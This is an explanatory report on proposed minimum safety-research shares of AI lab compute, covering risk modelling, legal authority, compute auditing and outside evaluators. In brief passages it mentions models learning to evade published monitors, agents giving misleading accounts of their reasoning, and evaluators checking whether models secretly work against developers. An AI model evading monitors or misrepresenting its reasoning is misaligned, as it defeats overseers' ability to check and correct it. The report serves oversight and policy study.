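A lab could lose very little by making a small shift. By Gan's formula, if one of three labs cut capability research by ten points and its two rivals did not, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to 31%. Arriving later and being less likely to win would lower its expected payoff by about 3.4%, but its better chance of surviving would restore nearly all of that. Each rival's expected payoff would rise by about 5%, because it would be safer and more likely to win.

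This is partly because the model starts labs at the share that suits them best, so a small move away from it is bound to do them little harm. The lab's 31% chance of winning also depends on the assumed value of a head start, which nobody has measured. If a head start mattered twice as much, that chance would fall to 29%. A lab close to bankruptcy, or one whose investors would leave after a single weak model, could lose much more.

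Publishing the safety research could multiply its benefit. Combining the results of Gan's two papers gives a rough estimate. Suppose one of three labs raises safety's share of its compute from 5% to 14.3% by taking compute from capability research, while its rivals keep their pace. The lab loses 1.2 months whether or not it shares its findings. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70% if the lab keeps them to itself, and to about 57% if both rivals can use everything it learns.

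Helping rivals is usually a reason not to publish research, but a lab can benefit from publishing safety research because it is also exposed to the danger its rivals create. Anthropic's release of the code from its two automated safety experiments fits this reasoning. The benefit would be smaller if methods that work on one lab's models fail on another's.

Rivals might also respond to better safety methods by moving faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive at every lab would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their original pace. But the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the risk falls only to 66%. Larger productivity improvements also lose between 26% and 34% of their benefit because the labs speed up. Capability spillover would add to the problem, since a published safety method that also improved models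 would speed up everyone who used it.

A leader can also choose to give up some of its lead. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US as a whole could slow down for a while and speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. A single lab could try something similar by giving safety a large share of its compute while it was clearly ahead and moving that compute back when a rival came close.

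The plan works only if the lab can tell when a rival is catching up. A competitor's strongest model may be unreleased, and a lab that waits for it to appear on a public index could lose its lead before then. The lab can reassign its chips within days, but it can't recover the missed research as quickly. It would do better to give up only part of its lead, and to do so early in the takeoff period, when a month of research is worth less.

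A lab's security affects how much it can slow down without falling behind. The AI Futures Project warns that US companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so China might obtain superhuman AI almost as soon as an American lab built it. A single theft could erase most of the lab's lead, even if it had never slowed down. Moving people and compute from capability research to security might therefore leave the lab further ahead of China at the capability levels that matter most, but it wouldn't help the lab stay ahead of an American rival that kept going.

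## What would a compulsory minimum safety share look like?

A lab that raises its safety share alone gives its American rivals a chance to overtake it. If the US government made every lab raise its share, no American lab would gain on another by refusing. The AI Futures Project published a detailed plan for such a rule in August 2026. A week earlier, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs had signed an open letter asking the government to help develop ways to slow automated AI development.

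The plan would require each lab to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, including training runs, experiments and the agents that work on them. A lab could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

Both minimums are shares of all compute. Safety would get five sixths (about 83%) of the 30% left for research, whereas Anthropic reported that safety got 6% of its research compute in one week in July.

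The AI Futures Project offers these percentages as examples. It is confident that strict limits should apply from roughly when the Automated Coder arrives, but its members disagree about whether to impose them today. For now it recommends a trial safety floor of 5 to 20%.

### What counts as serving customers

The customer floor moves chips from capability research to customers, so labs still earn money from them. Anthropic would have to at least double the share of compute it gives to customers, since paying and free users together accounted for at most 34% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Customers already waiting could use some of the new capacity, but Anthropic would probably have to cut prices to sell the rest.

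If demand has an elasticity of 2, a lab can double the amount it sells by cutting prices by about 30%, which raises its revenue by about 40%. At the elasticity of about 1.1 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for open models, it would have to cut prices by nearly half, and revenue would rise by only about 7%. But every lab would expand its sales at once, and customers respond less when the whole market gets cheaper than when one seller does. If the elasticity for the whole market is below 1, the labs' revenue would fall.

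A lab could also get around the floor by doing capability research through its customers. An outside company could buy inference from the lab, have the model attempt a million programming tasks, keep the successful attempts and sell them to the lab as training data. The lab would record the compute as customer service. If a tenth of its customer compute went to such work, capability research would gain 7% of the lab's total compute, more than doubling its legal allowance.

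The AI Futures Project would therefore ban labs from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on customer data or any other data they retain from serving customers. As worded, the training ban would stop a lab from training a misuse classifier on real attempts at misuse, which appear mostly in customer records. An exception for safeguards would solve this, but auditors would have to check that the lab used the records only for safeguards.

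### Publication instead of classification

The safety floor is harder to enforce than the customer floor because most research probably advances both safety and capabilities, and a lab knows far more than a regulator about what its experiments are for. The AI Futures Project proposes making the lab publish the work so that auditors don't have to classify it, an idea it says Evan Hubinger inspired. A lab that used its safety allotment to find a better training method would then use its own resources to develop a method that its competitors could also use.

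Requiring publication removes much of the reason to cheat. A lab that finds a method worth a month of progress gains a month on its rivals if it keeps the method secret and nothing if it publishes at once. However, the lab must use the floor's compute for published work either way, so choosing safety over capabilities saves it no compute. It might still choose capabilities if the results suited its own models better than its rivals', or if it could use them for some time before publishing. To limit that delay, the rule would need a publication deadline, which the AI Futures Project does not propose.

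Published research also isn't necessarily useful for safety. If auditors check only that the work is public, a lab that is short of researchers could meet its quota with experiments that need many chips and few people, such as running the same evaluation thousands of times. The AI Futures Project would adjust the rules until they seemed to produce safety progress, so someone would still have to judge the quality of the research. Outsiders could at least help judge it if they could read the code and results.

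The plan would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if labs used all of it for capabilities. Suppose a lab gives 70% of its compute to customers, 5% to published safety research and 25% to capability research. If it misused the whole 5%, its capability research would speed up by about 10%, assuming that the pace follows the square root of compute, as in Gan's model. The floor would rise to about 25% only after this trial had produced safety progress without too much capability progress. The same lab would then have 5% left for capability research, and misusing its whole safety share would raise that to 30%, making the research almost two and a half times as fast.

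By default, labs would publish the results of every job on the safety allotment and nearly all the code. Exceptions agreed in advance would let them withhold some kinds of code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers who wanted to withhold more would appeal to outside auditors, who would see the full records and have instructions to ensure that any capability progress became public. The auditors would then have to judge what counts as capability progress, which publication was supposed to make unnecessary, but only for the disputed material.

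### What publication costs

A lab keeps many of its secrets in the production code that a realistic safety experiment would use. If it had to publish that code, it might run its safety research on small or outdated models instead, and the findings might not apply to its frontier models.

In Anthropic's April experiment, only a trial on a production model showed that a promising method might not transfer. A lab that kept its production systems out of published research might never run such a trial. Publishing would also make monitoring and security research less useful, because an attacker could study a published monitor to learn how to avoid it, and a model trained on text describing the monitor could learn the same thing.

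Publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project proposes making all AI research public under an international agreement. Under a US-only rule, it would require companies to publish only their safety research. It notes that the harm from leaking secrets depends on whether Chinese companies would steal them anyway.

A major capability discovery made with the safety allotment would be especially hard to handle, because keeping it secret would reward the lab for doing capability research with its safety compute, while publishing it would help China. The auditors could instead share it only with the other American labs. That would remove most of the lab's advantage without giving the discovery directly to China, but outside researchers couldn't examine it, and having it at more labs would make it easier to steal.

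### How much the floors would slow progress

A lab that cuts capability research from 50% to 5% of its compute initially progresses at $\sqrt{5/50}$, or about 32%, of its former pace. The AI Futures Project assumes that spillover from the safety allotment is worth another 5 percentage points of compute for capability research. With that spillover, the lab progresses at $\sqrt{10/50}$, or about 45%, of its former pace.

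Requiring labs to publish their findings could make the spillover larger. If three equal labs each publish findings worth 5 points and can use all of one another's, each lab gains 15 points instead of 5. Fifteen is an upper limit, because the labs would often discover the same things.

The table applies Gan's equations to these cases, with all labs following the same shares. "Effective capability share" includes spillover.

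| Case | Effective capability share | Initial pace | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 100% | 18 months | 75% |
| Floors without spillover | 5% | 32% | 33 months | 12% |
| Floors with each lab's own spillover | 10% | 45% | 28 months | 19% |
| Floors with spillover shared by three labs | 20% | 63% | 24 months | 29% |
| Labs misuse the whole safety allotment | 30% | 77% | 21 months | 92% |

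The last case is worse than having no rule, because the labs stop giving safety research even the 5% of compute it had before. The case is extreme, but it shows why a minimum that nobody checks could be dangerous.

If labs cut capability research to 5% and kept safety at 5%, the chance of catastrophe would be about 40%. Without spillover, the slower pace accounts for 35 points of the reduction, and the larger safety share for another 28. These estimates depend on Gan's assumptions about the danger and how well safety research works. If safety research achieves nothing, Gan finds that floors raise the risk by about 5 points.

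Without spillover, the floors delay the end of the takeoff period by 15 months, which is longer than the year the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if the US halted. A rival that followed the original American path one year late would catch up in about month 23, when capability was only a quarter of the way through its range. With 5 points of spillover, the delay is about ten months and the rival stays behind.

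The best percentages therefore depend on the amount of spillover, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government track the capabilities of internal models and change the minimums if progress is too fast or too slow. Gan's own version of the minimums leaves 7.7% for capability research, which makes the delay exactly a year.

### Other ways to slow the labs

The AI Futures Project also considers a pause, a limit on which models may do research and a limit on risk. Each requires auditors to judge something different:

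| Rule | Example | What auditors would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All working chips serve customers | Whether any chips train or improve models |
| Published floors | 70% customers, 25% safety | Whether customers are genuine and safety work is public |
| Audited internal floor | No figure | What counts as safety research, and how much it advances capabilities |
| Older models only | Nine months since training | Which uses of AI count as AI research |
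| Risk limit | About 1% a month per company | The chance of an AI takeover |

The AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap. It is the easiest rule to check, but it would stop safety experiments as well as capability research, and people could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

An audited internal floor would let labs do safety research on their production systems without publishing it. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the lab would gain from using the work's capability insights in frontier models. The government would adjust the floor for that spillover. It could also subtract the spillover from the lab's capability allowance, so a lab with a 5-point allowance and 5 points of spillover would have no allowance left. This design protects secrets better than publication does, but it depends on auditors classifying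 research correctly and estimating how much it would improve a model that doesn't exist yet. The AI Futures Project prefers publication but considers the internal floor competitive.

The next rule would bar labs from using a model to conduct or assist AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. The AI Futures Project expects this to allow faster progress than the floors while models are weak and slower progress once they are strong. The public would probably get new models before the labs used them for research, and the rule would delay any influence a misaligned model could have on the training of its successor. The rule would have little effect if models improved slowly, so people who doubt that progress will accelerate might accept it.

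In Gan's model, a lag is riskier than a floor because it delays progress mostly near the end, when the models already in use are dangerous. Gan sets the lag at 21 months so that it causes the same one-year delay as the floors. Across ten versions of the safety technology, the lag's effect ranges from a 12-point increase in risk to a 36-point decrease, while the floors always reduce risk, by 15 to 71 points. The lag could do better combined with a safety floor, an option the AI Futures Project suggests.

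A lag also needs a definition of when training ends. Labs often keep training a model after its first release, so it could be unclear whether a small update restarts the nine months. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post raised this problem, and also worried that models would grow more capable while researchers had little practical experience of aligning them.

The AI Futures Project's ideal is a monthly risk limit. This would fix the risk and let the dates vary, whereas floors do the reverse. Several outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company over a coming period, and the government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. A lab could comply without slowing down by withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer design, neither of which counts towards a floor.

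In the AI Futures Project's example, limiting each of three companies to an average risk of roughly 1% a month would keep the total risk to about 40%. That is true if the takeoff period lasts 17 months. If the rule stretched the period to 30 months, the total risk would reach about 60%, and the average limit would have to be just under 0.6% a month to keep it at 40%.

Assessors would also have to estimate such small risks with no past takeovers to learn from, and companies would press for lower estimates. A government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A fixed percentage that applied to every lab would be harder to misuse in this way, and would make it easier to show that an official had ignored a violation.

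The Institute for Progress would act only after automated research crossed a danger threshold. It wants any earlier measures to have benefits, or at least few downsides, even if automated research turns out to be safe. A 5% floor for published safety research might meet that standard, since it would produce public research and take few chips from anyone. A rule that left only 5% for capability research probably wouldn't, because it could delay useful AI by more than a year even if automated research turned out to be safe.

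### Who could impose a floor?

The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could already make labs slow down with little preparation. A reader commented on its post that no law lets anyone do this. Federal agencies have only the powers Congress has given them, and the reader says no current statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability limits.

The reader discusses two laws that the government might try to use. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president economic powers in a national emergency. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that it does not authorize peacetime tariffs, and according to the reader, judges would probably be equally skeptical of using it to slow AI. Congress designed the Defense Production Act to make industry produce more of what the country needs in wartime. Using it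 to make data centers do less would be a novel interpretation that a court might well reject.

This is a commenter's legal analysis, not a court ruling, but the AI Futures Project partly concedes the point. It says some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and that creating an agency with the power to compel audits may require a new law. It suggests that state governments or agreements among companies might be enough for some proposals.

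The reader estimates that passing a new federal law and writing the regulations to implement it would take four to six years. Congress took well over a year to pass the Dodd-Frank Act even after the financial crisis, and the reader expects regulators to need another one to two years to write the detailed rules. The AI Futures Project's members expect the Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030, so the floors could take effect too late.

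Another reader objected that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A legislature can also write percentages and a starting date directly into a law, which avoids some of the wait for regulations. But it would then have to amend the law to change the percentages, unless it let an agency adjust them.

The government can also put informal pressure on labs, and commenters claimed that it had already done so in 2026. Pressure might delay a model's release, but enforcing a minimum safety share requires someone to check inside the lab, week after week, how it uses its chips. Labs have so far given outside evaluators access voluntarily, and a third commenter pointed out that a company could restrict that access as soon as an audit threatened its training plans. Bank examiners don't depend on a bank's cooperation because they have a legal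 right to enter.

### What existing laws require

The main AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois don't appear to require any particular amount of safety research.

The EU comes closest to setting a compulsory minimum. Companies can follow the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to giving "appropriate resources" to the people responsible for managing systemic risk, the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarizes the measure detailing this commitment as covering staff, money and compute. But the commitment sets no percentage, and the people who manage risk may do no research. A lab with a tiny alignment team could therefore argue that it complied by funding a good risk office.

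California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework for managing the risks of their frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists transparency reports, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster among the law's provisions. The cluster might eventually give outside safety researchers more compute, but it wouldn't change how labs divide their own.

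New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as largely following the other two, with duties to publish a framework, issue transparency reports, report serious incidents and register with the state. None of these duties sets a minimum for safety research.

Illinois law provides part of what a floor would need. Developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually to check whether they comply with the law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), these audits begin on January 1, 2028, and neither California nor New York requires them. Illinois also requires large developers to let employees report problems anonymously, and the AI Futures Project thinks whistleblowers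 might be enough to enforce a floor if the penalties were harsh.

Federal law could eventually go in the same direction. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft "Great American AI Act" that would have the government license the organizations that audit large developers.

A lab could use the Illinois law to make its safety share easier to enforce. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes the law as requiring large developers to implement the frameworks they publish, including their plans for internal governance and for risks from models they use internally. If a lab wrote a 10% safety share into its framework, the annual auditor would presumably have to check whether the lab met it. But the law doesn't seem to require a lab to include a safety share, and the lab could remove it at the next annual update.

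## Can outsiders check how a lab splits its compute?

To confirm that a lab gives 10% of its compute to safety research, an auditor would have to find out how many chips the lab uses, which jobs train models and which run them, whether the running models serve customers or the lab's own agents, and whether the research is for safety or capabilities. Each answer is harder to check than the one before. Other companies have records of a lab's chips, but often only the people who launched an experiment know what it was for.

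| Question | Best evidence | Who holds it | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips? | Filings and cloud bills | The lab and its suppliers | Good for dollars, fair for computing capacity |
| Training or inference? | Power and memory readings | Whoever runs the data center | Good in small tests, if nobody can alter the readings |
| Customers or agents? | Bills and request records | Mostly the lab | Good if the auditor can compare them with revenue |
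| Safety or capabilities? | Project plans, code, results and interviews | The lab | Depends on the auditor's judgment |

### Counting the chips

A lab's public financial filings report dollars, which are a poor guide to computing capacity. Cloud companies have better records because they bill labs for rented chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that regulators verify rules on large training runs by monitoring compute. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues developed a broader framework for governing AI through compute, and Heim and colleagues suggested that cloud companies could serve as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers". *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) builds on all three.

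A cloud company knows only about the chips it rents out, so an auditor would need records from every supplier. Google runs its own data centers, so no outside supplier could confirm how much compute Google DeepMind uses. The US government also collects less information than it used to. From October 2023 until January 2025, an executive order required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations.

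The auditor needs a reliable total because a lab could leave jobs out of its records. Suppose safety's share is 25% in the records, but they omit a tenth of the lab's compute, all of it used for capability research. The true share is then 22.5%. Comparing the records with the suppliers' bills would reveal the missing tenth.

### Telling training from inference

To train a model, a chip runs it forward to get an output, works backward through it to calculate corrections, and updates the model's parameters. Using a finished model requires only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the pattern of power use during training differs from the pattern when a finished model is running.

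Rahman and Tajdari tested whether an auditor could recognize this pattern from readings that Nvidia chips already produce. They recorded nine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. A classifier trained on these recordings separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. The readings don't reveal the model, its data or its settings. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip, while a more detailed method from another study added 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time.

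Even small errors matter when an auditor is checking a low limit. The classifier correctly identified 98.9% of training but mislabeled 3.06% of other work as training. If a lab used 5% of its chip-hours for training, an auditor relying on the classifier would estimate about 7.9%. The auditor could correct for this only if the error rates in the lab's data centers matched those in the tests. They might not, because the tests used machines with at most eight chips, all made by Nvidia, and many of Anthropic's chips come from other makers.

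The lab also controls the software that collects these readings, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware prevents tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid this problem by putting a separate probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work, and it was 97% accurate on models it had not been trained on. They also tested several ways of disguising training. Some made it harder to detect, but all slowed it by 28 to 69%.

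Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and an auditor who used their method would need physical access to the data center, probably continuously. The auditor could estimate how much of a lab's compute goes to training with a few hundred probes at random locations, as long as the lab couldn't move its training to chips without probes.

A training detector would be most useful for enforcing a pause. It would reveal much less about the share of a lab's compute that goes to safety, because safety and capability research both involve training and inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as the two become more alike.

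### Separating customers from agents

A chip can do the same work for a customer as for one of the lab's agents, so power readings can't reliably show which of them is using it. An auditor could find out from the lab's records, because every request comes from some account. Paid requests also produce bills, which an auditor can compare with the lab's revenue.

Suppose a lab claims to use 700,000 chip-hours a day to serve customers. It bills them for 1.2 trillion tokens a day, and a test shows that each chip produces 2 million tokens an hour, so the bills account for 600,000 chip-hours. The other 100,000 might be spare capacity for busy periods or service for free users, but the lab would have to show that. This check wouldn't catch an outside company that bought inference to produce training data for the lab, because the bills would be genuine.

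*Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference. It finds that commercial platforms already offer many of the necessary tools, but that these work less well when an operator doesn't cooperate. In all four governance scenarios it considers, verification is the main constraint.

### Judging what research is for

Sensors and bills can't show what a piece of research is for. Two teams could train the same small model for the same number of hours, one to learn how deception develops and the other to find a faster training method. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to read the project plans, code and results, and probably talk to the researchers.

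Automation could make this easier. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, including their written reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work. An auditor could read the instructions a researcher gave an agent and trace the agent's work to the experiments it launched. However, the agent's account of its own reasoning can be misleading, and the instructions might omit how the lab plans to use the results.

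### An audit of 400 job-hours

Suppose a lab has to give safety at least 25% of its research compute. The auditors get a complete log of its research jobs and convert the compute into equal job-hours, so that an hour on a fast chip counts for more than an hour on a slow one. They draw 400 of these job-hours at random, look up the job that each belongs to, and decide whether it was safety research. If 100 of the 400 were, they estimate a safety share of 25%, with a 95% margin of error of

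$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times0.75}{400}}\approx 0.042$$

or about four percentage points. The same sample would work just as well for a lab ten times as large. To halve the margin, the auditors would need 1,600 job-hours.

Outsiders have to sample compute hours rather than jobs. A lab might run a thousand tiny safety experiments and one enormous capability run, and a random sample of its jobs would then suggest that it did almost only safety research.

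Mistakes in classification can matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose safety really gets 15% of research compute, and the auditors recognize all of it but also accept 10% of the capability work as safety research. The share they measure is then

$$15\%+10\%\times85\%=23.5\%$$

The 8.5-point error is about twice the sampling margin. With a sample of 400 job-hours, the lab has about a one-in-four chance of appearing to meet the 25% minimum. If the auditors sampled 10,000, the lab would almost certainly fall short of the minimum, but the auditors would still be confident in a figure far above the true one.

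| True safety share | Average measured share | Range for 95% of samples of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 11–18% |
| 15% | 23.5% | 19–28% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 28–37% |

The error is largest for labs that do little safety research, because they have more capability work for the auditors to misclassify. Equal error rates in both directions wouldn't cancel out. If the auditors also rejected 10% of the real safety work, a true share of 15% would still appear as 22%.

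Auditors who knew their error rate could correct for it. If they accept exactly 10% of capability work, a measured share of 23.5% implies a true share of

$$\frac{23.5\%-10\%}{100\%-10\%}=15\%$$

They could estimate the rate by secretly adding projects whose purpose they already know, or by having a second team examine some of the same jobs in more depth. But the result depends heavily on that estimate. If the auditors know only that they accept between 5% and 15% of capability work, the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 19.5%, even before allowing for sampling error.

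The auditors should examine the largest jobs individually and sample the rest. If one training run uses 30% of the lab's research compute, about 120 of the 400 job-hours will come from it, and misclassifying that run could change the measured share by 30 points.

Reviewing all 400 job-hours would cost $30,000, at half an hour per job-hour and $150 an hour for the reviewer. Even if the lab spent a hundred times as much on preparing records and answering questions, the total would be about $3 million, compared with Anthropic's $10 billion quarterly compute bill. Finding reviewers who understand frontier research but have no stake in a lab would be harder.

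### What labs could report

Labs could start collecting much of this information before anyone audits them. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics of how far labs have automated their research and how this affects progress and oversight. One metric is how a lab divides its compute among evaluation, experiments, internal inference, service to customers and several stages of training. They suggest using one classifier to label the jobs on a computing cluster and another for the records of agents and chats. They think this is fairly feasible because labs probably already track compute closely to control costs and plan ahead.

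This metric would separate customers from internal agents, but it doesn't separate safety from capabilities. Some of the other metrics would help with that:

| Metric | What it could add to a check on safety shares | Sensitivity, according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by activity | How much compute is available for research | High |
| Compute as a share of research spending | A comparison with the lab's accounts | Moderate |
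| Researchers by team | The size of the safety teams | Moderate to high |
| Staff surveys by team | Whether AI speeds up safety work as much as capability work | Low |
| AI's role in major decisions | Whether AI helps to divide compute among teams | High |

Chan and colleagues also suggest using researchers' compute budgets as one measure of their performance. A lab that reported those budgets by team would come close to disclosing what share of its compute goes to safety, although some people on safety teams might work on capabilities and vice versa.

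Compute figures are sensitive because competitors can learn from them how large a lab's resources are and how productively it uses them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Such totals wouldn't be enough to enforce a minimum share for safety. If three labs of equal size gave safety 25%, 25% and 4% of their research compute, the industry figure would be 18%, and nobody could tell from it which lab had fallen short. The government would need each lab's figure, even if it kept those figures secret.

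Labs could also report inaccurately. Chan and colleagues warn that a lab might understate how much research it has automated because it fears government intervention. They suggest that outside organizations check the data or collect it themselves. Labs also organize their research differently, so their figures may not be comparable unless they all use the same categories.

### Evaluators inside the labs

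An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside a lab, ideally with the same access as an employee. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit evaluators from several organizations. It says they will monitor its published compute figures, verify its safety practices and report incidents.

The first high-access arrangement has begun. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story from October 15, reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Not seeing the architecture could hinder an audit of compute, because work on better architectures is capability research. The lack of customer data may matter less if METR can still see total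 tokens and bills.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge the redactions in public without revealing what it had to leave out. Other evaluators have less access. Those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, started at this level.

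Some evaluators also have financial ties to the labs they examine. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, to evaluate it. A number of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although labs provide access and free tokens.

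OpenAI's November agreements, which fall short of Altman's pledge, give its four assessors narrow tasks. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Their announced tasks also don't include measuring how OpenAI divides its compute, so their work won't show whether it kept its 20% promise.

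OpenAI also has considerable control over the evidence. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

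Interviews are important for checking how much compute goes to safety, because a log won't include requests that managers refused, such as those from the Superalignment team. People who know about such refusals may now be more reluctant to talk, because OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz thinks the firings could discourage others, whether or not they were justified. An auditor should be able to choose whom to interview and speak with them privately.

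### What METR could see

As an outside reviewer, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and judged that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to answer similar questions accurately. Labs would face the same difficulty if they tried to measure the share of compute going to safety by asking researchers how they used theirs.

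METR could find these weaknesses by reading Anthropic's argument, but it could check only some of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public information, some of which METR had seen through its other work with the company. The review also covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. A lab may already be using a better model for its research by the time outsiders finish reviewing its claims.

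For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private data on how the companies used AI. Each company approved what METR disclosed about it. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Competing labs will therefore share sensitive information with one evaluator under some conditions, but this exercise was about misalignment and did not measure the share of compute each lab used for safety.

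METR got much closer to the relevant compute records in its eleven-week study of Anthropic's acceleration. It had data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each area, as well as results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. An evaluator with this much access can therefore answer at least some questions about a lab's compute.

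Outsiders still couldn't check METR's reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the important kinds of evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive.

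Evaluators can also have more evidence than they can read. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the evidence. Mother Jones quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, who found that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An audit of 400 job-hours would avoid some of this problem, because people could review every case and use AI mainly to find relevant documents.

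### Is the check worth the cost?

McCandlish's concern about secrecy is reasonable for research methods, but it applies much less to a safety share. Anthropic has already published its figure, so an evaluator could confirm or dispute it without revealing how the company trains its models. The evaluator would need to see sensitive project records, but the public would need only the share, the definition of safety, the margin of error and an estimate of how often the reviewers misclassify work. A lab that had agreed to an audit shouldn't be able to redact any of those four items.

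Relabeling is harder to prevent. A lab that knows how auditors classify projects can write its plans to fit their criteria, and researchers may honestly disagree about what a project was for. A year later, auditors could check how the lab had used the results of the projects they sampled. If a supposed safety experiment had mostly helped train a stronger model, they could reclassify it and revise the earlier share. This would come too late to prevent the work, but it would make false labels riskier for a lab that expected further audits.

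Even if auditors mistake 10% of capability work for safety work, they can tell a lab with a 5% safety share from one with 25%, since the two ranges in the table above don't overlap. They can't reliably tell 20% from 25% unless they know their error rate well. A regulator could therefore set the required share somewhat higher than the level it wants, or penalize only large shortfalls.

Audits can also measure changes more accurately than levels. If auditors consistently count 10% of capability work as safety work, an increase in the true safety share from 10% to 20% appears as an increase from 19% to 28%, so they detect nine of the ten percentage points. To keep the error rate stable, they would have to use the same definition each time and have each new team review some old cases.

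## Could rival labs hold to a common minimum share?

A common minimum protects a careful lab from being overtaken only if its rivals comply. In a simple example, two equal labs each choose a high or a low safety share. Both survive with a probability of 80% if both choose a high share, 60% if only one does, and 50% if neither does. The survivors compete for a prize and split it evenly if they made the same choice. Otherwise, the lab with the low safety share gets more than half because it had more compute for capability research.

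The table shows one lab's expected share of the prize, which is its chance of surviving times the part it gets.

| This lab's share | Rival's share | If a lone low spender gets 60% | If a lone low spender gets 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Low | High | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| High | Low | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Low | Low | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a lone low spender gets 60% of the prize, each lab does best by matching its rival. It prefers a high share when its rival chooses one (0.40 against 0.36) and a low share when its rival doesn't (0.25 against 0.24). Such labs mainly need a little assurance about each other, since a high share is the better choice for any lab that sees more than a 20% chance that its rival will choose one too.

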